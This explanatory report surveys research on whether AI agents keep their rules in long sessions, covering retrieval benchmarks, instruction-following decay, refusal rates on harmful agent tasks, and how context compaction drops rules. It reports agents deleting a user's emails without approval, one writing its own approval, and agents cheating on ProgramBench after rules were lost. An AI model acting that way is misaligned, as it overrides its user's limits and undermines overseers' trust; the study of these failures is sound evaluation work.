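| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, OpenAI version | 100% at 256,000–512,000 tokens | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | MRCR, Google version | 91.8% at 128,000 tokens | 54.0% at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks search | 85.9 at 256,000 tokens | 68.1 at 1 million |
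| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks search | 91.1 at 256,000 tokens | 79.4 at 1 million |

The Gemini figures come from Google DeepMind's July 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. A month later, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported 97.0% for that model at 128,000 tokens. Agentpedia reports the Claude figures from Anthropic's June system card. The tests differ, so the scores are better suited to comparisons within a row than between companies.

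In GraphWalks, the input is a list of links between nodes, and the search task is to follow the links outwards from a starting node. Chroma points out that a longer input means a larger graph, which makes the task itself harder. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on a simpler version that only requires finding the nodes that link directly to a given one, so much of its loss on the search task probably comes from the search itself and not from difficulty in finding text.

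These scores were also measured under good conditions. OpenAI reports the best result across effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before answering, and the Mythos 5 results used maximum effort, according to jc-aiwiki. A service that chooses a lower setting to save money may get worse results.

Small models do much worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), an independent test from November, ran NoLiMa on two small open models. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% to 17.2%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On a question-answering task from RULER, where questions share more words with the text, Qwen2.5-7B only fell from 86.4% to 77.0% over the same range. The study's own method, which adjusts the positional encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa scores to 56.5%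 at 4,000 tokens and 29.1% at 32,000, but accuracy still fell by about half between the two lengths.

A correct answer does not prove that the model found the needle, since it could be a guess. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore requires the model to cite the needle as evidence. It adapts NoLiMa to inputs of up to a million characters, or roughly 250,000 tokens, and includes facts that contradict general knowledge. Such facts more closely resemble company rules, which often differ from what a model would otherwise assume.

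### How much of the loss is in the middle?

A high MRCR score limits how low accuracy can be in any part of the input, even though the scores don't show accuracy by position. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%. If a third of the passages to be found were in the middle third of the input, and all of the model's errors were there too, its accuracy there would still be 88.9%. It made no errors between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so its accuracy did not drop in the middle at those lengths. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 54.0% at a million tokens, so under the same assumption its accuracy in the middle could be as low as zero.

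Studies that varied position give more direct evidence. Chroma put its needles at 11 positions and found no notable difference in accuracy across positions, though accuracy fell as inputs got longer. Modarressi and colleagues found that as questions required more steps of association, accuracy depended more on input length and less on the needle's position. RULER provides no such evidence because Hsieh and colleagues did not control position.

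The strong middle effect found in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how well the best models of late 2026 find explicit facts. For weaker models, there is now better evidence that accuracy falls as inputs get longer than that it falls for facts in the middle. Theorists find that a token's influence in trained models follows a U-shape by position, but this need not contradict the experiments, because a token with relatively little influence can still have enough for the model to answer a question about it.

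For developers, this makes shortening the input a more reliable remedy than moving a sentence to the start or end. The Decoder describes another Chroma test, in which models answered questions about past conversations. The models did worse with the full history than with only the relevant parts, even though both contained the needed information.

### From recalling a rule to applying it

Retrieval tests measure prompted recall. The question indicates that something in the input matters and provides words or ideas to search with. Finding one poem among eight in a million tokens therefore doesn't show that a model will also keep to a rule in an input of that length.

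The office manager's agent gets no such help. When it reaches a supplier's checkout page, it sees a button marked "Confirm purchase" and has to recognise that pressing it counts as placing an order. Nobody asks the agent, "What did I say about placing an order?", a question that would closely match the rule.

NoLiMa, by Modarressi and colleagues, suggests that the wording of the cue can matter a lot. In one comparison, a model correctly answered 98.5% of direct questions about a fact but only 25.9% of indirect ones. Even the indirect questions cued the model to look for something, which a checkout page does not.

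Even a model that finds the rule may not follow it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs reduce performance even when the model retrieves what it needs. Unlike a question about Yuki, the rule also conflicts with the agent's task, which is to get chairs.

Retrieval tests also usually end after one answer, whereas an agent may have a hundred opportunities to break a rule during a single job. If it applied the rule correctly 99% of the time, independently at each opportunity, it would complete only about 37% of such jobs without a violation.

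A model that recalls facts poorly from a long input may still follow a rule placed there. A rule at the start of a prompt can shape how the model processes everything after it, just as putting the key before the list helped GPT-3.5-Turbo search it. Developers also train models to follow instructions, whereas a sentence about Yuki among book extracts has no special status. Researchers therefore have to measure obedience separately, by giving a model a rule and then a reason to break it.

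OpenAI's announcement suggests that a model can be good at finding facts in long inputs and still fail to follow earlier instructions. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. The announcement doesn't name these models, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the immediate predecessor, already scored 91.5% on MRCR at up to 512,000 tokens.

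An operator who checks a long-running agent by asking it to repeat its rules is therefore testing whether it can recall them, not whether it obeys them. The agent's answer also puts a fresh copy of the rules at the end of the input, so the agent may then obey them better than it would have without the check.

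## Experiments on obeying rules in long inputs

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) began each conversation with a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points. Later requests made the rule inconvenient, for example by asking for the pros and cons of several approaches. At the point of the test, they split each conversation into two copies so that testing recall would not influence obedience. In one, they asked the model to restate its rule. In the other, they made the next ordinary request and checked whether the model obeyed the rule.

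The experiment covered seven models at five points between the 3rd and 12th turns. The reported averages imply about 79 failures in 875 answers, and in 88.6% of failures the model could still restate the rule. Similarly, the office manager's agent could answer "I need your approval first" when asked about the rule, but still place the order without approval. A longer context window or a better search tool would not help with such failures, because the model already has the rule.

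The failures are weaker evidence about the effect of conversation length. Gemini-3.1-Pro produced 47 of them, and its success rate fell by 10 percentage points between the 3rd and 12th turns. DeepSeek-v4-Flash made no errors. Across all seven models, success was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, so most models followed a single rule about as well after a dozen turns as at the start. An answer also counted as a failure if it followed the rule but handled the request badly, so these rates may understate how often the models obeyed the rule.

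### A debugging session with eight rules

Gamage reported that prohibitions faded in a harder test, with eight rules at once and up to 25 turns. The test covered 12 models in 4,416 trials, usually 30 for each combination of model, version and session length.

The model had to find out why a web application had lost its connection to a cache. In the second turn, the user told it to read a policy file containing the eight rules and acknowledge them. After three specific requests, the script only prompted the model to continue investigating. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the script prompted the model for a detailed report on the incident, and software searched the report for broken rules.

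Three rules required every answer to begin with "STATUS:", include the incident number INC-08453, and end with a fixed audit marker. The other five prohibited bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

In the version of the experiment without added tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. In the same sessions, it included the incident number in every report, including the 63% of reports at turn 13 that had bullet points.

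#### Why required text is a poor warning sign

Required text is the easiest part of a policy to monitor. Checking for the incident number takes one search, whereas checking a prohibition means searching for everything that would break it. But the model can copy the number from its earlier answers, so it could keep including the number even if the policy file were no longer in the input.

Suppose the office manager tells the agent to put the reference "Chairs-40" in every message and to order nothing without approval. Once the agent has included the reference in fifty messages, seeing it in the next one is almost no evidence that the agent will still follow the approval rule. A better check would use Zhu and Yuan's method of copying the session, making a request that tempts the agent to order, and observing what it does with a simulated shop.

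#### Do all prohibitions fade?

Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade and requirements persist, but the detailed results support a narrower claim. The table shows the percentage of reports that obeyed the rules, again without added tool descriptions. The last two columns are averages over all six session lengths, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | No bullet points, turn 16 | No bullet points, turn 25 | Three requirements, average | Five prohibitions, average |
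|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73 | 33 | 20 | 99 | 82 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60 | 27 | 10 | 79 | 85 |
| Nemotron 120B | 77 | 60 | 63 | 84 | 91 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Most of the loss in compliance comes from the ban on bullet points. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but compliance with the other prohibitions mostly held steady. On average, Qwen and Nemotron followed prohibitions more often than requirements, because both models often left out the required closing audit marker.

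Bullet points may be a special case because models use them habitually, especially in detailed reports like the one the script requested. Gamage argues that difficulty doesn't explain the results, since the incident number rule was also "hard" and models kept following it. But copying nine characters from an earlier answer is a different kind of task from suppressing a habit. If habit is the explanation, models are most likely to break a ban on placing orders when an order is the obvious next step, such as on a checkout page.

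#### Dilution or copying?

Gamage attributes the fading to dilution. The added tool descriptions test this explanation because they make the input much longer. At turn 5, they lowered Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points from 73% to 50%. From turn 10 on, they made little difference, with compliance averaging 34% without them and 37% with them. If the amount of text were the main cause, compliance should have stayed lower with the longer inputs.

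Copying fits this pattern better, because a bulleted list in one answer becomes an example for the next, and both versions had the same number of earlier answers. Gamage acknowledges that copying may have inflated the decline and suggests repeating the test with a history of perfect answers, which would separate the two causes.

The third version of the experiment, which tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B with neutral tool descriptions, also gives evidence against a simple effect of length. The cloud-computing descriptions had raised the share of trials with at least one broken rule by about 13 percentage points in Gemini and 7 in Llama. The neutral descriptions were somewhat longer, yet they produced only 38% of this effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama. The meaning of the added text therefore seems to matter more than its length in these two models. Mistral, Qwen and Nemotron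 were not tested with neutral descriptions, so the cause of their failures is still unknown.

#### How far the results carry over

Detailed results exist for only four of the 12 models, and one of those, Gemma, was almost unaffected. For the other eight, Gamage reports only the share of trials in which a model broke at least one rule. Between turns 5 and 25, without added tool descriptions, this share rose from 3% to 47% in Llama 3.3 70B and from 23% to 70% in Claude 3 Haiku, but fell from 10% to 3% in GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial from the start, so this measure could not show any decline in its compliance.

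Several of these models date from 2024, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The rules are also only stand-ins for real safety rules, some of which training reinforces. The longest inputs were only about 35,000 tokens, so the experiment is good evidence that models can follow a written rule less reliably as a session of ordinary length goes on. It provides only weak evidence of how quickly this will happen with any particular safety rule in a current model.

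### Studies that seem to disagree

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, reports almost the opposite pattern. The study used more than 8,000 prompts and 15 kinds of rule to test whether three models would still follow a formatting rule when the prompt also gave them other work. Adding five arithmetic problems lowered compliance by 17 to 20 points, depending on the model.

Prohibitions were among the most robust rules, while rules that required something at the end of the answer were the most vulnerable. Adding a single arithmetic problem to the prompt lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a required closing phrase by 50 points.

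Mittal compares this to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later. A ban on commas applies at every word, while a required closing phrase is due only after hundreds of tokens of other work. The explanation is plausible, but each kind of rule was tested with only six different prompts, so the individual figures are rough.

The two studies agree more closely when similar rules are compared. In both, models largely obeyed bans on particular words. In Gamage's sessions, compliance with the ban on "however" never fell below 90% in any of the four models. Required closing text was prone to omission in both studies, and Qwen ended its reports with the audit marker in fewer than half of cases at every length. The clearest difference is that models kept including required text at the start or in the middle of answers in Gamage's long sessions, where they had their own earlier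 answers to copy from, whereas Mittal's prompts were single requests.

#### A requirement that fades

Earlier answers do not always keep a model following a requirement. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) studied the files of standing instructions that coding agents read at the start of a session. The file included an instruction to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, three Claude models produced about 16,000 functions. Without the instruction, the agent wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions, so all the compliance in the other sessions came from the file.

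On average, each additional function in a session lowered the odds that the agent would include the comment by 5.6%. At that rate, compliance that started at 80% would fall to about 56% after twenty more functions. The actual decline was less regular. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics page, but did not fall steadily when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so another study needs to confirm it.

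Copying from other functions could lead the agent to break the rule as well as follow it, because every function without the comment is an example of leaving it out. In sessions with an omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and compliance after that averaged 55%. Compliance was also lowest, at 45%, in the only task that changed existing code, where the surrounding functions had no such comment. McMillan warns against concluding much from this difference, because the tasks differed in many other ways.

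Whether a rule forbids or requires something is therefore a poor predictor of how long a model will follow it. The strength of the habit the rule opposes seems to matter more, as does whether the recent text contains examples of obeying or breaking the rule.

#### Why one study finds a decline and another hardly any

The average in Zhu and Yuan's experiment hardly changed over 12 turns, while Mistral's compliance with a ban on bullet points halved between turns 5 and 13 in Gamage's sessions. The number of rules may partly explain this difference. When Mittal gave o4-mini one rule and no extra work, it always complied, but when it had five rules, it obeyed all of them in only 55% of cases.

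The models also differed. Zhu and Yuan tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and still found large differences between models. Finally, their users stated the rule directly, whereas the debugging agent had to read it from a file.

### Refusals that come from training

Long inputs can also affect trained refusals, because surrounding text can interfere with a model's ability to recognise that a request is harmful.

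*When Refusals Fail* tested this with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents with simulated tools, such as posting disinformation on social media. The experimenters kept the tasks the same and added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. When the added text was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell to about 10% at 200,000 tokens according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to its results section. GPT-5 refused often at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the input approached the model's limit of 128,000 tokens, then rose.

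To tell whether a change in refusal rate reflects a change in safety, a researcher needs to know whether the model could have done the task at all. At 200,000 tokens, Grok could not complete even the harmless versions of the tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not make it more dangerous in this test. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, which suggests that some of the additional refusals came from confusion.

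The timing of a refusal also matters, because an agent that searches for a victim's address before declining to write a threatening letter has already done part of the harm. Some agents refused only after using a tool, and these late refusals made up a larger share of the total when inputs were longer, especially in Grok.

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that fifteen models still responded safely to an average of 95% of openly stated harmful requests in inputs of 64,000 tokens. The models did worse as inputs grew longer when they had to infer the harmful purpose, but position had little effect. This resembles the newer results on finding facts, where length also mattered more than whether the text was in the middle.

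### Where to put a rule

In these studies, "placement" can mean either the channel through which a rule reaches the model, such as the system prompt or a tool's description, or the rule's distance from the start or end of the text.

*The Compliance Gap* compared channels for delivering instructions across 192 sessions. Its models had to check a set of files one at a time, although they also had a tool that could check them all at once. Compliance was 26% when the instruction was in a tool description. This may help explain why Mistral obeyed the ban on bullet points in only 73% of reports even at turn 5, since it also received its rules through a tool. The parallel is imperfect because the user explicitly told Mistral to read and acknowledge its rules.

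"Content" here means the wording of the request, which explained four times as much variation as placement. The options were a plain request to check the files, an explicit ban on reading them in batches, an appeal to the user's authority as a senior auditor, and an urgent deadline. With the plain request, none of the six models complied in any of 60 sessions. With the explicit ban, four models complied at least 90% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o never did. An operator whose rule is failing should try stating it more explicitly before moving it, and then test the new wording on the model in use.

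McMillan tested distance by moving the instruction within a 250-line file.

| Line of the 250-line file | Functions with the required comment |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

These differences could be due to chance, although an effect of up to about six points is still possible. The result doesn't contradict the U-shape in long inputs. A file of 250 lines is only a few thousand tokens, all near the start of the session, so moving a line within it hardly changes the line's distance from the agent's latest work.

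*When Refusals Fail* tested much greater distances by putting irrelevant text either before or after the description of the task. Performance on harmful tasks declined faster when the irrelevant text came after the description, which left the description far from the point where the agent had to act. This is evidence that instructions work better near the end of a long input, but the test measured how well agents carried out a task, not whether they obeyed a restriction on it.

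#### What vendors advise

According to McMillan, Anthropic recommends putting instructions at the end of long prompts rather than near the start. The evidence mostly supports this for a single request about a long document. The agents did better when their task description came after the irrelevant text, and theories of attention predict that the last part of the input has a strong influence. But some models in 2023 were also good at finding facts at the start, so the evidence for choosing the end over the start is weaker than the evidence for choosing either over the middle.

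The advice to put rules near the end of the input is harder to follow in a long agent session, because new text keeps being added after them. The office manager's approval rule was the last sentence of the first message, but two hours later it came before all the quotations and delivery terms the agent had read since. An operator's system prompt also gets farther from the end as the conversation grows, because it comes at the start. To keep a rule near the end, software has to repeat it.

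Practitioners also commonly advise keeping instruction files under about 300 lines. McMillan found no benefit from this. Compliance was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line file, and a statistical comparison favoured no effect of file size by about ten to one. Much longer files could still lower compliance, and a short file is easier for people to check.

### Reminders

Gamage proposes re-injection, which means repeating the prohibitions in the conversation before compliance drops to 50%. Gamage calls the turn at which this happens the "safe turn depth". Mistral obeyed the ban on bullet points in 53% of reports at turn 10 and 37% at turn 13, and a straight line between these two points crosses 50% at turn 10.6. For Qwen, the safe turn depth is 7.1. Gamage therefore proposes repeating the rules at least every ten turns for Mistral and every seven for Qwen.

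The paper's abstract states that re-injection restores compliance, but none of the three versions of the experiment included a reminder. Re-injection is a reasonable proposal that still needs testing.

The 50% threshold is also far too low for a safety rule, because it allows the model to break the rule in half of its reports just before each reminder. Mistral's compliance was already down to 73% at turn 5, the first point measured, so a 95% threshold would require a reminder before then. Qwen's figure fits only the sessions without added tool descriptions. With them, Qwen obeyed the ban in only 10% of reports at turn 5, so an operator would have to measure the decline with the tools that the agent will have.

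Mittal tested reminders directly. The reminder format introduced the rule as an "important formatting instruction" and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. The table gives the percentage of answers that obeyed the rule.

| Model | Original request only | With five arithmetic problems added | Reminder format with five arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
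| o4-mini | 86.1 | 66.7 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.3 | 72.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.9 | 70.4 | 98.1 |

The improvement is large, but the last two columns differ in more than the reminder. The original requests combined a rule with a writing task, such as an essay entirely in capital letters. The reminder format kept the rule but dropped the writing task, so the model had less to write. This may be why compliance was higher with five arithmetic problems and a reminder than with the original request alone.

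A second experiment compared matching prompts with and without the reminder sentence, most of which contained several rules. The reminder produced an average gain of only 1.7 to 5.8 points. In individual conditions, the effect ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but much of this spread is probably chance because each condition had so few prompts. A general reminder to follow all the rules may therefore do little when there are many, and Mittal suggests a separate reminder for each rule.

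Formatting rules may also make the main task harder. In the reminder format, o4-mini solved 85.9% of single arithmetic problems, compared with 93.3% when the prompt contained no formatting rule. An operator who adds reminders should therefore check that the agent still does its work properly.

A correction can work better than a general reminder. In *The Compliance Gap*, one corrective message mid-session made the model check the files individually in all 30 sessions that used the plain request. These models could comply all along. But a correction requires someone to notice the violation, and it comes too late for an action that can't be undone, such as a binding order for forty chairs.

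A reminder is probably most useful just before the action that the rule restricts. For example, the harness could add "Do not place an order until I have approved it" whenever the agent opens a checkout page. The rule would then be close to the decision, and the agent would not have to recognise that the rule applies. McMillan recommends software that repeats a rule during the session but did not test it, and the other experiments did not time their reminders to a particular action.

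## Experiments on summarising an agent's history

A harness can remind an agent of a rule only if it still has the rule, and compaction can remove it, as happened with the office manager's agent. Experiments published in 2026 measured how often compaction removes rules and how often agents then do what those rules prohibited.

### How compaction works

Most harnesses compact a history in four steps:

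1. The harness counts the tokens in the history, typically after each of the model's turns, and starts compaction at a threshold. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives a default of 90% of the context window. AWS's *Compaction*, a page of Amazon's cloud documentation, gives a fixed default of 150,000 tokens for Claude models.
2. It sends the history to a model and asks for a summary. This is usually the model that does the job, but OpenClaw's *Sessions and memory*, a guide to an open-source agent, lets users choose another.
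3. It removes the old messages and puts the summary in their place, usually keeping the system prompt.
4. It tells the model to continue. The model now works from the system prompt and the summary, and nothing in them indicates what the summary left out.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, summarising shrank histories of 100,000 tokens by a factor of 182 on average. The summaries were at most 28% longer than those of 10,000-token histories, despite covering ten times as much material, so a longer history leaves less room in the summary for any one rule.

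The prompt used to request a summary also affects which parts of the history are kept. One prompt from Anthropic covers whatever would help the model continue, such as the state of the work and the next steps. OpenClaw's prompt, called Pi, has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.

Some harnesses drop old messages without summarising them. Chen compared four methods, using sessions that began with a rule and ended with a request to break it.

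| Method | What the model still receives | Runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recent turns only | The latest messages | 38% |
| Hierarchical summary | A summary built from smaller summaries | 36% |
| Single summary | One summary of the older history | 26% |
| First and recent turns | The opening message and the latest ones | 0% |

Keeping the first turn worked because the rule was always in that turn. This method would preserve the manager's approval rule, but not a spending limit the manager added an hour later. Docker's limit on the number of messages avoids this problem because it never removes what the user wrote.

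Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another method, which clears the oldest tool results and leaves a placeholder for each. This also keeps the user's messages, but it could remove a rule that the agent read from a file. The agent in Gamage's debugging sessions read a rule this way.

### Does losing the rule cause the violation?

Chen's main experiment, published in June 2026, covered seven models and nine tasks. In each session, the agent received one rule, continued with routine work, and was then asked to do what the rule prohibited. Software checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an email to an address outside the company. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke the rule. Each model's figures are based on 27 runs.

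| Model | No rule given | Rule in the full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

DeepSeek broke the rule in 16 runs after compaction, compared with 10 when it had never received the rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The evidence that compaction increases violations overall is much stronger. In a larger experiment with five of the models, compaction raised the violation rate by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

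GLM-5.1's own summaries usually kept the rule, so Chen removed it by hand for the deletion test described at the start of the report. The violation rate was 60% without the rule and 0% with it restored. Both conditions used the same model, request and summary apart from the rule, so the missing rule must account for the difference. The test covers only one model, but the other models' results fit the same explanation. In 81 ordinary compaction runs, the agent broke the rule in none of the 18 where the summary kept it and in 40% of the 63 where the summary dropped it.

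#### Swapping the summariser

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the percentage of 15 runs that broke the rule, for the five organisation-specific rules only.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM's good record in the main experiment came largely from its summaries. When it acted on DeepSeek's summaries instead, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. An operator who switches to a cheaper summariser can therefore make an agent less safe without changing the agent itself.

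Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure and the agent does not. The claim about the summariser is well supported, but the claim about the agent goes too far. When both agents were given summaries by DeepSeek, the DeepSeek agent broke the rule almost three times as often as the Claude agent.

#### Where the rule is and what it forbids

Whether compaction affects a rule can depend on the channel that carries it. Chen gave three models the same policies through four channels. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the policy was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. Violations did not increase when the policy was in a system message that the harness preserved. However, the office manager probably can't edit the system prompt.

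Compaction increased violations of organisational rules by 50 points and of trained norms by 6, and this gap was consistent across the tasks. The smallest increase for an organisational rule was 33 points, for a rule about where to deploy software. The largest for a norm was 14, for a ban on deleting a live database. Compaction never led a model to disclose a social security number or switch off audit logging. A safety test that covers only such universally recognised harms would miss most of the problem.

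#### How severe was the compaction?

When Chen cut the limit on summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Fifteen words barely leave room for the task, so the results at the tightest limits are weak evidence about ordinary software. But long jobs involve repeated compaction, and the losses build up. Violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds.

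The effect also appeared in existing agent software. DeepSeek broke the rule in 13 of 20 runs with a summarising component in LangGraph, and in all 20 with an AutoGen component that keeps only recent messages. These runs show that common software can lose a rule, but they still used Chen's scenarios, in which the user asks for the forbidden act, so they don't measure how often users would be harmed in practice.

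### The inbox experiment

An agent can also break a rule lost in summarising without being asked to. *Lost in Context Compaction* (August 2026) tested this with an inbox, after a reported incident in which an agent deleted a real user's emails.

The experimenters gave 460 emails, totalling about 157,000 tokens, to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights. They told it to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the agent's history when it passed 100,000 tokens. A script then sent the agent messages such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion.

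The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. It deleted emails in 13 sessions when the first message after compaction restated the rule.

The summary omitted the rule in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in two of the 25 where the summary kept the rule (8%). These figures are less precise than they look, because the experimenters made only 20 summaries and continued each one with five different phrases.

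The experiment also had no comparison sessions that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some deletions may have happened because the agent was further through the job and deleting was the natural next step. Restating the rule provides a cleaner comparison, since the sessions with and without the restated rule started from the same summary and inbox. Restating it prevented more than half of the failures, so the missing rule did matter.

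The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions where the rule was in its context. In one, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while already deleting. A summary can alter the task as well as omit a rule, and at least one changed the request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional emails and spam. Restating "don't act until I tell you to" doesn't correct that change to the task.

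### Which rules survive a long history

The same study measured retention on a larger scale with a test suite called ConPact. The experimenters added one of 15 rules to the first user message of a long history, compacted the history, and used a second model to judge whether the summary still contained the rule. Three sets of histories covered tool use, online research and chat. The table shows the percentage of rules that some of the methods retained.

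| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| No summary, five most recent turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The study's headline figure of 17% retention is an average over these methods and two others, but hardly any of them had a rate close to it. One combination kept 98% of the rules, while simple methods that don't write a summary kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini's better results are more impressive because it was tested on longer histories than the other models, about 220,000 tokens against 100,000.

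The chat histories were an especially hard test because the experimenters made them long enough by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics. A rule in the first conversation could seem to belong to a finished exchange, even though it began with "For the rest of this session". Retention was also low in the research histories, most of which came from a single uninterrupted job, so joining conversations doesn't fully explain the low retention.

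#### Later rules survive better

When gpt-oss-120b summarised a tool-use history with the Pi prompt, the summary kept 36% of rules from the start, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. This differs from the U-shape, where the start has an advantage over the middle. The experimenters attribute the higher figure for late rules to their closeness to the summary request, which comes straight after the history.

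They tested this by halving the histories to 50,000 tokens. Retention rose to 59% at the start and 70% in the middle but barely changed at the end, as their explanation predicts. People often state their rules at the start of a job, where this kind of summary is most likely to drop them.

Introducing a rule with "This is an important constraint" raised its retention from 9% to only 22% with gpt-oss-120b and the Anthropic prompt. Repeating a rule helped up to about ten times, with little further gain after 30. Shorter histories helped much more, with retention reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens. But a harness that compacts at 10,000 tokens has to summarise much more often, and each new summary could drop the rule.

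#### Rules that people wrote themselves

The experimenters also tested 126 rules from real requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved 17.5%, a higher share than with the planted rules, because agents sometimes repeated a rule while working.

The effect on behaviour was smaller than one might expect from these figures. The experimenters offered a model two responses, one of which followed the rule. After compaction, it chose correctly 80 to 86% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 50% for guessing. Even with a method that kept fewer than 1% of the rules, it chose correctly 80% of the time. Many of the rules may have matched what the model would have done anyway, or it may have inferred them from the remaining text.

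#### A full history is not always safer

The experimenters ran the same two-choice test on the planted rules with the full history. In the tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant response 46% of the time without a rule and 65% with the rule at the start of the history. The rate rose to more than 98% when they put the rule after a summary of the history instead.

The rule had therefore lost much of its influence before compaction removed it. Turning compaction off would have solved only part of the problem. A short summary followed by the exact rule did better than the complete history. Chen's models never broke a visible rule, but the uncompressed history in the GLM-5.1 test was only 5,900 tokens long.

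### Rules against cheating on ProgramBench

Long programming jobs can require dozens of compactions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (October 2026) tracked three rules through such jobs. The tasks came from ProgramBench, where an agent receives a working program and its documentation and must write its own version. The rules forbid the agent to copy the original, use the internet, or derive its version from the original. They appear only in the first message, and at each compaction the study's harness replaced the whole history with a summary.

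On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Rules went missing even though the prompt asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", so a general request to keep constraints was not enough. Once a summary omits a rule, the model usually has no text from which to restore it in the next one.

Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked 0.51 of the three rules on average and never lacked all three, while 80% of GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries lacked all three. At the lowest threshold in the study, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted its history about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the late summaries came mostly from models that dropped more rules. The rise from one missing rule to more than two may partly reflect which models produced the later summaries.

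#### Scores that don't reveal the loss

Task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were nearly the same whether the harness compacted the conversation at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. An agent that forgets part of its program can reread the file, but it can't recover forgotten rules this way because they existed only in the conversation. An operator who judged compaction by these scores alone would conclude that it did no harm.

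This was not true of every model. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research, GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 0.60 with late compaction and 0.38 with the earliest. The study also tested saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it. This did not improve scores, and it would preserve a rule only if the agent looked it up in the file.

#### Did the missing rules lead to cheating?

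According to the study's main text, cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain when it started. A more detailed analysis in the appendix supports this claim for only one of the three models, Claude Opus 4.6, which cheated in 12 runs and started before any compaction in 10 of them. The two GPT models cheated in 21 runs and started before compaction in only one. In 15 of the 21, they first broke a rule after a summary had omitted it.

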